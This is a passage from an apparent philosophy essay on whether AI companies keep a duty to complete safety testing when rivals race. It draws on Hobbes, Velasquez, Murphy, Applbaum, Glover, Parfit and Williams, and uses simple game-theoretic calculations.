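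The objection applies to AI because the industry has more than one market failure. Suppose one company dominates the market and charges far more than its costs, and a challenger could break its hold by releasing a model early. If the challenger finishes its tests first, it avoids an unpriced risk, but the leader keeps its market power for longer. The early release might be more efficient.

Heath accepts the theorem but replies, in a passage that Moriarty quotes, that it rules out sweeping generalisations and still allows case-by-case judgement. He holds that every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, and that a firm should be a good custodian of resources that exist to satisfy human needs. The conditions of perfect competition then serve as rough guides to which profits are likely to be illegitimate.

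Moriarty finds this unconvincing. When two producers fix a high price, their customers are still better off than if they had bought nothing, so the benefits of individual exchanges can't explain what is wrong with collusion. Heath could look at the effects on society as a whole instead, but then he faces the problem of the second best again. Moriarty thinks only evidence about what happens when people follow a rule could settle whether that rule makes markets more efficient.

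Endörfer and Larue add that companies often can't know what efficiency requires. A factory that pollutes a river can't assume that the efficient amount of pollution is zero, because its customers downstream might prefer some pollution and cheaper goods. The factory would need to know exactly how much pollution they prefer. Heath asks too much of companies if he expects them to find that amount, but too little if he asks only that each deal benefit both parties, since a monopolist's deals do that too.

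These are good objections to the claim that each of Heath's rules always makes a market more efficient. They are less useful for defending a race whose main harm is catastrophic risk. The theorem shows only that correcting one failure may make matters worse, and whether it does depends on the size of the failures. In the example above, an early release would need more than $8.5 billion in additional benefits to offset its risk. Breaking a rival's market power might be worth that much in a very large market, but anyone defending the race has to show that it is. The objections are stronger when the risk is small, as with a writing assistant that sometimes loses a document.

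It could also succeed if delay itself carried a catastrophic risk, for instance because a reckless company would take the careful one's place. The two failures would then be of similar size, and restraint by the careful company could leave everyone less safe. Whether this is true depends on the companies involved and can't be determined from the theorem.

Lack of knowledge is also a less serious problem here than in the river case. A company doesn't need to calculate the efficient level of danger to see that it gained three months by cancelling a test for dangerous abilities. Mejia and Mass complain that few managers have the training to recognise a morally objectionable market failure. That is a fair criticism when the issue is pricing or advertising, but an AI company's own safety staff can usually tell its managers what a cancelled test was for.

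Endörfer and Larue would still keep a rule against such conduct. They propose giving up the aim of perfect efficiency and asking instead what market participants could justify to one another. Companies could then tolerate some market failures, such as a harmless level of air pollution around a steel mill that provides good jobs. But they would have to avoid exploiting failures that foreseeably place severe burdens on third parties.

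Endörfer and Larue's rule about foreseeable harm includes harms that a company should have known about. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by not testing its model and so never learning that it is dangerous. A developer that cancels a test because it fears the result already has enough warning for the rule to apply.

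## The view that the duty lapses when rivals do not restrain themselves

Some people accept that every AI company ought to slow down, but hold that this duty lapses while rivals race, because a company that slowed down alone would only lose its place to the others. Philosophers defended this idea long before AI companies existed.

### Hobbes's two senses of obligation

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without any power strong enough to keep them all in check, a condition now usually called the state of nature. He thought they would fight mainly for gain, for reputation, and out of distrust, since anyone who waits may be attacked first. An AI company could race for any of these reasons.

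Hobbes thought that reason shows people how to escape the state of nature by following rules he called laws of nature. The first is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it. The second is to be willing, "when others are so too", to give up the right to do whatever one likes. If others won't give up that right, nobody is obliged to.

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the laws of nature always bind a person's conscience (*in foro interno*), so he must want them to take effect, but do not always bind his actions (*in foro externo*). Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and ensure his own ruin, although the laws are meant to preserve life. But someone who has sufficient security that others will keep the laws, and breaks them anyway, is seeking war.

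On this account, a company may release early if it has good reason to expect its rivals to race, but not if it knows they are waiting and sees a chance to take their customers. In terms of the two games described earlier, Hobbes allows a company to race if it lacks assurance that the others will wait, but not if it would race whatever they did.

Hobbes treats agreements similarly. In the state of nature, a reasonable suspicion makes an agreement void if neither side has yet done its part. But the suspicion must rest on something new, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot release him from performing. Suppose two AI companies agree to run full tests although both know that a third is racing. Neither can later back out because the third is racing. And once one side has done its part, the other must do the same. Hobbes calls anyone who thinks otherwise a fool, because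 a known cheat can find allies only if they misjudge him.

Hobbes also permits people to break his laws only for self-preservation. Finishing three months of tests would rarely mean certain ruin for a large company, and Meta's Muse succeeded despite its delay. Another of his laws forbids clinging to things that are superfluous to oneself and necessary to others, which might describe a rich company protecting its market share at the expense of strangers' safety. The self-preservation limit is weaker than it looks, though, because Hobbes lets each person in the state of nature judge what his safety requires.

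### Velasquez's argument about multinational companies

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez applied this reasoning to companies that operate across borders. Velasquez (1992), in *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good*, considered whether they have a moral obligation to contribute to goods that the whole world shares. The argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. Moral obligations do not exist in a state of nature, where no common power can make everyone keep them.
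2. Multinational companies compete in such a state, because no international agency can compel them all to contribute to the global common good.
3. A company that contributes alone pays a cost that its competitors avoid, while they share the benefit.
4. Competitors might still cooperate without an enforcer if they dealt with one another repeatedly, or if each could show the others that it was reliable. For some global goods, neither is possible.
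5. Multinational companies therefore have no moral obligation to contribute to those goods.

Velasquez's examples were protecting the ozone layer and avoiding global warming. He called the conclusion "deplorable" and urged creating an international agency that could enforce contributions.

The first step is the easiest to dispute, even as a reading of Hobbes. Velasquez acknowledges in a note that scholars disagree about it. Michael Oakeshott thought that Hobbes recognised no moral obligation in the state of nature, A. E. Taylor thought that he did, and Philip Kain suggests that he contradicted himself. Velasquez assumes the first reading and says he wants to pursue its implications even if Hobbes did not mean it. The passage about conscience suggests something in between, an obligation that survives in the will but may not require action. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an essay on Hobbes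 and international order, starts from the view, found in recent historical work, that it is a distortion to use "Hobbesian" to mean "realist", the label Velasquez gives his own defence.

Thomas Donaldson argued in *The Ethics of International Business* (1989) that realists about nations must be wrong, since nations do cooperate. Velasquez replies that much cooperation is possible, but that certain crucial forms of it will still fail among multinationals. His argument therefore depends on the details of each case, and AI differs from the ozone layer in both respects he singles out.

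### Repetition and signals in the AI race

Velasquez cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how self-interested players can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 3 if both wait, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose that each waits until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). This is more than one when *d* is above one half, so waiting is then the better choice even for a selfish company.

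Frontier AI companies seem to be well above that threshold, because there are few of them, they watch one another closely, and they release models often. If *d* is 0.9, a company can expect nine more rounds, so it gains 1 and loses 9 by racing first.

The calculation changes if one round can settle the contest. Suppose a company that races alone has a chance *q* of gaining a lead that its rival can never close and that earns it 4 in every later round. Compared with mutual waiting, each later round is worth 1 more with probability *q* and 1 less with probability 1 − *q*. Over nine expected rounds, the total gain from racing is 1 + 9(2*q* − 1) = 18*q* − 8, which is positive when *q* is above four ninths, about 44 percent. The chance looks much smaller than that for an ordinary release, since recent leads have lasted only days. It might be larger for a model that could greatly speed up the development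 of its own successors. Nobody knows how likely such a lead is, and a company that believes the chance is high enough has the same motive to race even if it is wrong.

Repetition also fails to protect restraint if companies can't see what their rivals are doing. A release is public, but a model's abilities may stay hidden for months inside the company that built it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased model. With *d* at 0.9 and no chance of a decisive lead, racing in secret leaves a company worse off if a rival discovers it after six rounds, but better off if discovery takes seven.

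Velasquez cites the economist Robert Frank, who argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that visible emotions can help people recognise who is trustworthy. Companies can instead let outsiders inspect their work, and Anthropic's contract with Accenture could serve as such a signal of trustworthiness. An audit is informative only if a careless company would fail or refuse it. If the auditors see only finished models, rivals learn little from a clean result about what the company is training now.

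Velasquez's argument holds only if rivals do not interact repeatedly and cannot signal to each other. Neither condition is clearly met when companies decide how long to test a model before releasing it, so his argument does little to justify shortening those tests. It is stronger for secret development, especially if companies believe that the next breakthrough could end the competition. Where the argument fails, that still does not establish a duty of restraint, because cooperation could benefit companies without being something they owe.

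### Replies to Velasquez

The journal that published Velasquez's article printed two responses in the same issue. In *Alternative Approaches and Assumptions*, Fleming (1992) found the conclusion "disturbing", although the sentence he quoted from Velasquez is cautious: "It is not obvious that we can say that multinationals have an obligation". According to the summary in *Should Business Ethics Be Different in Transitional Economies?* (Cordeiro, 2003), Fleming replied that the lack of an international authority is irrelevant, and that companies follow their own interests and know they operate in "the goldfish bowl of international media".

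Customers and the press may reward a company that behaves well on its own, which challenges the idea that such a company makes itself prey. This reply matters to someone who thinks, like Hobbes, that the duty to act depends on what one would lose by acting. But it works only for conduct that outsiders can see, and they would usually not notice that an AI company had cancelled a test.

Cordeiro supports Fleming and argues that companies should act ethically even if there is no philosophical case for it, because a company that people perceive as unethical will eventually lose business. He adds that this perception need not be accurate. That makes the incentive less useful, because a company might gain more by improving its reputation than its testing. Cordeiro also warns against relying only on the reactions of customers and other stakeholders, especially in turbulent times.

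The second respondent, Walter Gulick, was more sympathetic and called the paper persuasive. Gulick (1992), in *International Business and the Common Good*, observes that multinational companies have increasingly escaped government control by playing governments off against one another. If so, the companies are partly responsible for the lack of an enforcer. A company that threatens to leave any country that regulates it can hardly use as an excuse that no regulation protects it from its rivals. The same applies to a company that lobbies against a common safety rule and then cites the lack of one as its reason for racing. Gulick also advises anyone planning to regulate international business to avoid utopian schemes.

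Palmer (2001), in *Multinational Corporations and the Social Contract*, tries to show on Hobbes's own terms that multinationals should restrain themselves, though he does not respond directly to Velasquez's 1992 argument. He treats companies as rational and self-interested, and accepts that a multinational can survive the ruin of one country by moving elsewhere. He argues that it should still avoid destabilising conduct, because if every company behaved that way, governments everywhere would collapse, and the companies with them; a company that overlooks this resembles Hobbes's fool.

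Palmer concedes that the strategy may work for any one company. This seriously weakens his argument, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains by racing even when it knows where universal racing leads. His proposal for enforcement is stronger. Any country where a multinational has a branch could prosecute that branch for what the company did elsewhere, so no world government would be needed. Governments have protected the ozone layer in a broadly similar way, using their own national laws to phase out the most damaging chemicals under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. An AI company that wants to sell in many countries faces the same kind of pressure, but one that operates only in its home country or gives its models away for anyone to download faces much less.

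### What the race permits toward bystanders

Even if rivals have no duties to one another, it does not follow that they may endanger people outside the race. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, point out that for Hobbes the state of nature is a relation between particular parties. In a civil war, the two sides are in a state of nature with each other, but members of the same side are not. An American AI company might likewise be in a state of nature with a Chinese rival but not with its American neighbours, who live under the same government as it does. A right to defend itself against the rival would not include a right to endanger those neighbours.

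Hobbes's theory gives less protection to strangers abroad. He says that in the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. Anyone who uses his theory to defend the race would have to accept that a company owes nothing to people in countries whose governments have no power over it. Most people would reject this, since these strangers are neither competing with the company nor threatening it.

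Silver and Garofalo defend a weaker claim than Velasquez's. They distinguish a justification, which shows that an act was not wrong, from an excuse, which grants that it was wrong but shields the person from blame. They think competitive pressure can at most excuse wrongdoing. One of their examples is Allied Irish Bank, which people blamed for reckless lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Its former chairman, Dermot Gleeson, told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have gleefully taken its customers within a week.

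They suggest that a firm is excused from an obligation if keeping it would put the firm at a competitive disadvantage, because that threatens its vital interests. This condition is easier to meet than Hobbes's, which requires certain ruin. But the excuse applies only if we treat a firm as something like a person whose survival matters in itself, and few people who appeal to competition would accept that. Most individuals who work in the firm can't use the excuse. On their account, a company that cuts its tests because its rivals did may escape blame, but it still has the duty.

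### Whether fairness limits the duty

A different argument for relief appeals to fairness rather than the state of nature, and comes from work on beneficence, the duty to help others. Some moral theories require people to keep helping until further effort would burden them as much as it helped anyone else. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, objects to the unfairness of the sacrifice rather than its size, because when many people do nothing, those who comply must do the others' shares as well as their own. He proposes a compliance condition, under which the demands on someone who complies should not exceed what they would be if everyone complied.

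Suppose ten people could relieve a famine by giving $100 each. If five refuse, a theory that aims only to do the most good may require the other five to give $200 each. Under Murphy's condition, each still owes only $100.

The condition seems to suit a company whose rivals are racing. Suppose three months of tests cost it $20 million if everyone waits, but $300 million if its rivals race and take its customers. The extra $280 million results from the rivals' failure to do what they should. If the condition applied here, the company would not have to bear it.

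The company would still owe a sacrifice of $20 million, so its duty would shrink but not lapse. If the losses build up evenly over the 90 days, $20 million pays for about six days of delay. The company might do better to spend the money on more testers and run the most important tests before its planned release date. Fairness therefore does not support abandoning the tests altogether, even if Murphy's condition extends to restraint.

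There is good reason to doubt that the duty lapses. Murphy understands beneficence as a collective responsibility that can be divided into shares, but a duty not to endanger people is harder to divide. Suppose a factory can treat its toxic waste for $1 million, but its rivals dump theirs in the river and undercut its prices, so treating the waste costs it another $4 million in lost orders. The factory is worse off because of its rivals, but it is not cleaning up their waste, and the people downstream have as strong a claim as before not to be poisoned by the factory's own. Likewise, an AI company that finishes its own tests is doing only its own part, though its rivals' conduct makes that more expensive.

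Ordinary morality also treats the duty to help differently from the duty not to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports general agreement that people need not make severe sacrifices to help others. A doctor, for example, need not enter a deadly epidemic without protection. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* describes the prohibition on harming others without justification as the general ethical principle most plausibly considered self-evident. Competitive pressure might sometimes count as a justification, but an argument about how to share the burden of helping does not show that it does.

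A defender of the extension can reply that testing reduces a risk, and that nobody has to eliminate every risk regardless of the burden. Drivers endanger pedestrians whenever they go out, and how much care they owe depends partly on how burdensome that care is. This is true, but the burden that usually counts is that of the precaution itself. If a haulage firm loses contracts to rivals whose drivers go without sleep, few people would say that its own drivers may now do the same. The lost income might make the firm less blameworthy if it were close to bankruptcy, but it wouldn't make tired drivers any less dangerous.

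Murphy's condition does apply more naturally to safety work that goes beyond making a company's own products safe, such as funding research that everyone uses or building defences against attacks made with other companies' models. If rivals refuse to contribute, it is unfair to expect one company to pay for all of it.

### What the view still requires

Hobbes holds that the laws of nature require an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" even when they do not require the act itself. A company that is waiting for assurance that its rivals will slow down must therefore want to slow down too, and try to bring about the conditions in which it could. Velasquez similarly calls for an international agency.

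Part of this duty applies immediately. Hobbes expects a person who is willing to keep the laws to keep them "when he can do it safely". Some precautions put a company at almost no competitive disadvantage, such as a test that takes an afternoon or a private warning to other developers about a dangerous flaw. Its rivals' behaviour gives it no reason to skip these.

Hobbes's other laws of nature limit the terms a company should offer its rivals. Nobody making peace may keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. A leading company would break this rule if it proposed that its rivals pause while it went on training. Hobbes also requires people in a dispute to accept an arbitrator, since nobody is a fit judge in his own case. A company offering peace on his terms therefore could not insist on deciding for itself whether its rivals have kept their word.

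Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is sincerely willing to slow down if its rivals do. A company can say it would without committing itself to anything. Its conduct doesn't settle the question either, because Hobbes thinks a person who acts as the law requires still breaks the inner obligation if he meant to break the law. A company that finishes its tests only because its new chips arrived late, for example, has not shown that it is willing. A company would give better evidence if it specified in advance what assurance it needed, as some safety policies try to do, and then slowed down when it got that assurance. It could not reasonably demand certainty, since Hobbes asks only for sufficient security.

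The duty to seek peace applies only where there is hope of obtaining it, so a company might claim that agreement with its rivals is hopeless. That claim would be more believable if the company had made them a serious offer. A company that turns down a fair and verifiable common limit can no longer defend its racing on the grounds that its rivals are racing too, and would have to argue that the race itself is acceptable.

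## The view that the duty stands whatever rivals do

Some philosophers hold that a company must not endanger outsiders even when all its rivals are doing so. The rivals' conduct may make the duty harder to keep, and may be a reason to blame a company less for breaking it, but it does not end the duty.

### Taking the high road

One of Heath's rules for business is to "take the high road". He borrows it from sport, where a good player does not start playing dirty when her opponent does, and sometimes loses as a result. Heath thinks this takes more self-control than any other part of sportsmanship, because she has to suppress both her desire to win and her urge to punish the cheat by cheating back. He denies that one side's foul gives the other permission to commit one, though players sometimes call such retaliation "evening things up".

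Heath calls competition the most important excuse for misconduct in business, because companies that behave well fall behind rivals that don't, as athletes do when their rivals take steroids. By contrast, a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no reason to do the same. Heath criticises other business ethicists for ignoring competition, but he writes that a rival's wrongdoing is "at best an excuse" for doing wrong, "never a justification".

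Heath also admits that his rules are extremely demanding. Competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from keeping all of them in the near term, so he presents them as an ideal. But this admission concerns the whole set of rules, which cover everything from misleading labels to lobbying, so a company that can't keep them all may still be able to finish a particular safety test. Even if nobody can have a duty to do what no company in a real market could do, a company may therefore still have a duty to finish that test. If it must fall short somewhere, it should do so where nobody's life is at stake.

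### What an excuse changes

Suppose robbers threaten to kill a taxi driver unless he drives them away from a bank. A court may well excuse him, but the police may still stop the car, and he should tell them what he knows as soon as he is free. By contrast, a woman who pushes away an attacker is justified, so a bystander who understands what is happening has no right to hold her back.

On Heath's view, an AI company that releases a model early because its rivals have cut their tests is at best like the taxi driver. Its managers may deserve less blame, but the company should still warn the people it has endangered, fix or withdraw the model, and pay for harm it has caused. Others may also try to prevent the release, and a regulator that blocks it or an engineer who refuses to work on it does not wrong the company. If competition justified the release, the company could complain that they were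 obstructing something it was entitled to do.

Justified acts can create debts too. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive. He acts rightly, but he still owes the owner for the damage. Unlike the company, he may do the same in the next blizzard. A company with only an excuse should try to avoid facing the same choice again, for instance by keeping enough cash to survive a delay, or by not promising customers a release date before the tests are complete. Its excuse also gets weaker each time. A company surprised by a rival's launch has a better excuse than one that has cut its tests before every launch for two years.

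### What companies owe to outsiders

The main argument for the view is that the people in danger made no bargain with the racing companies. A shopkeeper may stop serving a customer who refuses to pay, but he may not take the money from a passer-by. Similarly, when one company cuts its tests, a hospital patient in another country has done nothing to lose her claim against a second company.

Some duties between competitors plausibly depend on reciprocity. Suppose two companies lawfully agree not to hire away each other's engineers. If one breaks the agreement, the other may start hiring too, because the loss would fall on the company that broke it. An industry code can contain both duties that depend on reciprocity and duties that don't. For example, it might forbid members to disparage one another's products and require them to test for dangerous abilities. A rival's breach could release a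 company from the ban on disparagement, which protects the rival, but not from the duty to test, which protects the public and would exist without the code.

The company may still complain of the kind of unfairness Murphy objects to. It can pursue that grievance against its rivals by exposing them or asking the government for a common rule, but it has no right to shift the burden onto the public.

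Heath compares business ethics to a Geneva Convention, a pact that guards against a race to the bottom. A pact often lapses when one side breaks it, but under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an army must not attack civilians even if its enemy does. The comparison therefore doesn't necessarily support a company that wants to follow its rivals.

The argument assumes that people have a duty not to endanger strangers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it or can enforce it. Someone who accepts Velasquez's premise that obligations require an enforcer will reject that assumption, but then has to accept that people have no duty to avoid endangering strangers abroad when no one can enforce it.

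### What the rules of a contest can permit

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum examines people who claim that their work permits them to harm others in ways that would usually be wrong, such as lawyers who argue for what they know to be false and politicians who smear their opponents. He concludes that institutions and the roles they create ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" of this kind.

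He sorts the usual defences into pairs of easily confused claims, one that may be true but justifies little and a false one that would justify a lot if it were true. Voters may expect politicians to deceive them, for example, but they do not consent to it. Likewise, most people who follow the news expect AI companies to race, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to bear the risk. In a passage that Heath quotes, Applbaum points out that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to deceive him about the car's defects, but this doesn't entitle the dealer to do so. The buyer has at least chosen to deal with the dealer, while bystanders to the AI race have made no such choice.

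Like Heath, Applbaum denies that an act is morally permissible just because it is legal. He distinguishes what an institution may allow from what a person within it may do, so a company could do wrong by releasing early even if the government is right not to ban early releases.

Applbaum's most promising defence, in his view, appeals to fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens. Philosophers normally use this principle to show that someone has an obligation, but Applbaum uses it to show that competitors may sometimes treat one another in ways that would otherwise be wrong. It could explain why a company that has profited from hard competition can't complain when it loses. It is much less plausible for outsiders, because although many of them gain from cheap AI, using a chatbot to plan a holiday doesn't amount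 to accepting a share of catastrophic risk.

Managers sometimes say they are acting for the shareholders rather than for themselves. To test this defence, Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and poisons other people for his own benefit. In Roland, everyone does the same things on behalf of somebody else, and takes pride in his loyalty. The victims are no better off in Roland. Applbaum holds that a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, whether it comes from a contract killer or a "contract liar". If shareholders have no right to endanger strangers, they can't give that right to their managers.

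### Whether holding back makes a difference

A company might accept all of this and still argue that its restraint would protect nobody. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could make the same argument.

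How far a company can excuse itself by pointing to its rivals depends on whether all of the harm would happen without it, whether it adds to the harm, and whether it makes the harm more likely by pressing others to go faster.

Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and either model alone would have enabled the same attackers to shut down the same hospitals. Each company can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. If only the effects of each separate act mattered, neither person would have acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

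Responsibility is harder to assign when one company, A, releases first and B follows without adding to the harm. Parfit attributes the harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If B would have released its model whatever A did, both companies would have had to act differently to prevent the harm, so both belong to the group. If B released only because A had, A could have prevented the harm alone, so B is not in the group. The principle is therefore more lenient toward a company that would have waited if its rival had than toward one that would have released anyway and cites its rival afterwards.

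Two companies can't both excuse themselves by saying that their own restraint would have made no difference. If each would have waited on seeing the other wait, as in the assurance game, either could have prevented the whole harm by waiting.

Defenders of the duty can accept that B may release a model that adds no danger. The duty forbids companies from imposing serious risk on outsiders, and B's release imposes none. B would be just as free to release it if the danger already existed for an innocent reason, such as a scientific discovery that anyone could look up.

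Releases that add no danger are probably uncommon. They are most plausible where the danger comes from criminals, because someone who can already misuse A's model may gain little from an equally capable one. But a second model does add to the risk of accidents. If each model has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by malfunctioning, B's release nearly doubles the chance of at least one disaster, from 2 percent to 3.96 percent (1 − 0.98²).

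An added risk can also seem negligible because it is spread over so many people. In a story by Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral scruples. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, and this time each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. The villagers go hungry again, although no single bandit has caused any villager a noticeable loss. Under Glover's "principle of divisibility", each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. Glover applies the principle only to harms that come in degrees. An election, for instance, is won or lost outright, so a single vote that doesn't change the winner contributes nothing to the result. An AI disaster might also be all or nothing, but its probability comes in degrees.

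Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises a similar question about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal. Besides the people who died or fell ill, many others allegedly suffered harm too slight to perceive. She agrees with Parfit's treatment of such effects. Imperceptible effects can also add up to a great deal in AI. If a release raises the risk of death by one in a million for each of 8 billion people, it causes 8,000 deaths on average, though none of them could detect the change in their own risk.

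Finally, a company can make harm more likely by pressing its rivals to hurry. Glover uses the word "spiral" for cases where the number of people doing something leads others to join them, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling. To take an invented figure, suppose that each early AI release provokes 0.6 more on average. Those 0.6 lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 releases, including the first. If every release carries the same risk, a company that counts only the danger from its own model counts 40 percent of the danger it creates. Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

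A refusal can encourage others to show restraint. If Glover's scientist takes the weapons job, the other candidates will only complain about the lack of work. If he turns it down on principle, he may make such research slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a company that publicly finishes its tests might make it easier for safety staff at other companies to insist on finishing theirs.

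Glover thinks side effects like these often defeat the scientist's excuse, but not always. He imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of another job, who might be right, on balance, to take the work. Few frontier AI companies are in that position, since their rivals and the press watch what they do. Even so, an argument from consequences can't guarantee that a company should hold back no matter what its rivals do. Defenders of the view also have to appeal to what the company owes the people it would endanger.

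### When restraint costs influence

A company that holds back alone may lose its customers, and with them its best researchers and its influence on regulation. Critics conclude that the duty is self-defeating, because if only careful companies obey it, careless ones will take over the market and outsiders may end up in more danger than before.

Influence is valuable partly because it can help bring about a common rule, but restraint may also be needed for that. Parfit points out that an enforced solution to a prisoner's dilemma benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each party is tempted to leave the work to others. He thinks such solutions often depend on some people who are disposed to do their share even when doing so is worse for them. Whether one company's restraint would help bring about a common rule in AI is an empirical question, and the company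 might lose its market without achieving this.

Even if it does, the objection succeeds only if the company's duty is to minimize the total risk. Defenders of the view can say that its duty is to refrain from imposing serious risk itself. Philosophers call such a principle a constraint. Preston-Roedder's *Civic Trust* defines a constraint as a principle we should not violate even when violating it is the only way to prevent more violations of the same kind. We may not steal a wallet, for example, even to give the money to famine relief.

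A duty to reduce total risk depends much more on what others are doing than a duty not to endanger people does. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. If four others are ready to do so, a fifth rescuer should save ten people elsewhere. In the same way, an AI company can leave a piece of shared safety research to others who are already doing it well, but it must still avoid endangering strangers with its own model.

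The two duties can require opposite actions. Suppose a careful company's early release would carry a 1 percent risk of disaster but keep out a reckless rival whose model would carry a 1.5 percent risk. Under a duty to minimise total risk, the company should release, whereas under a constraint it should wait and oppose the rival by other means, such as warning the government.

It may seem strange to care about people's safety and yet accept the larger risk. Bruns (2021) uses the name "paradox of deontology" for the general problem that constraints forbid us to harm innocent people even when doing so would prevent greater harms of the same type. Glover attacks a related idea from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that someone who follows this principle avoids doing wrong himself,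 but other people will probably suffer as a result.

Glover discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller will shoot one. Glover thinks a traveller who refused in order to preserve his integrity would give his own virtue too much weight. The argument from the victims is less open to this criticism, since it rests on the claims of the people in danger, not on the company's purity. But in Williams's case all twenty captives will die if the traveller refuses, so even the one he shoots is no worse off if he accepts. The AI example could be similar. If the same people face either a 1 percent or a 1.5 percent risk, they would presumably choose the smaller one.

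Applbaum leaves room for such cases. His test is whether each person who bears a burden could reasonably accept the reasons for it. He thinks normally forbidden ways of harming people might pass this test when the prohibition defeats its own purpose, or when breaking it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He adds that professional adversaries typically don't meet these conditions.

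To claim this exception, a company would need good evidence that a more dangerous model would otherwise take the place of its own, that releasing its own model early would prevent this, and that the people it endangered would be safer as a result. It would also need to show that no safer method, such as running the most important tests first, would work. Proving that it would lose customers would not establish any of this. Anyone who allows the exception has to give up the claim that the duty holds in every conceivable case. But the release would then be justified because it makes the people at risk safer, and a rival's misconduct would still not be enough to justify it.

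## The view that a safer company should stay in the race

Some frontier AI companies say that if they dropped back, less careful companies or hostile governments would lead the field, and everyone would be in more danger. On this view, a company stays in the race mainly to protect the same people whom the duty of restraint protects, rather than to avoid losses of its own.

The worse-rival argument differs from the view that a rival's racing releases a company from its duty of restraint. That release would let any company, careful or careless, choose whether to race. The worse-rival argument applies only to a company that is safer than whoever would take its place, and it implies that such a company ought to stay in the race even if its owners could sell it at a profit. It also depends on the actual results of staying, so if the company is wrong about them, its only defence is that it made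 an honest mistake.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the argument its best-known form in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George, a young chemist in poor health, can't find work, and his wife has to support their small children. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who will pursue it with more zeal.

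George can argue that refusing the job would make things worse, whereas Glover's scientist could argue only that refusing would make no difference. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, implies that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was far from obvious and used the case to argue against the theory. He objected that it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and that it treats George's opposition to these weapons, which is part of what his life is about, as just one more preference to weigh against the others.

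The objection about George's life applies more to an engineer deciding whether to join an AI company than to the company itself. But George can also keep the zealous chemist out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, an advantage most companies lack. A new AI company doesn't keep anyone out, so it is more like a chemist who opens a second weapons laboratory because the first one is careless. The first laboratory continues, and may work faster now that it has a competitor.

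### Rival states and rival companies

Fudenberg and Koh name Marc Andreessen (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) as writers who have argued that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen treats Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk and urges Western companies to build as fast as they can. He dismisses the fear that AI itself might cause a catastrophe, so in his view there is little danger in racing to weigh against the benefit of winning.

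Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes that danger seriously. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the United States needs a comfortable lead over China, partly to have time to make very powerful systems safe. His version of the argument therefore requires the leader to slow down at some point, because a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work.

Arguments about rival states support keeping a country ahead, not a particular company. If one American company delayed a release for three more months of tests, other American companies would still be competing with Chinese ones. A company that cites competition with China as a reason not to delay has to show that the delay would change which country leads.

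Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. Under the method he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic would publish safety techniques that others could adopt and attract talented people through responsible practices, which would press its rivals to match them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

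Amodei denies that staying in the race means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the method works better for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his case rests on both the company's influence and the older worry about who wins.

### How companies make restraint conditional

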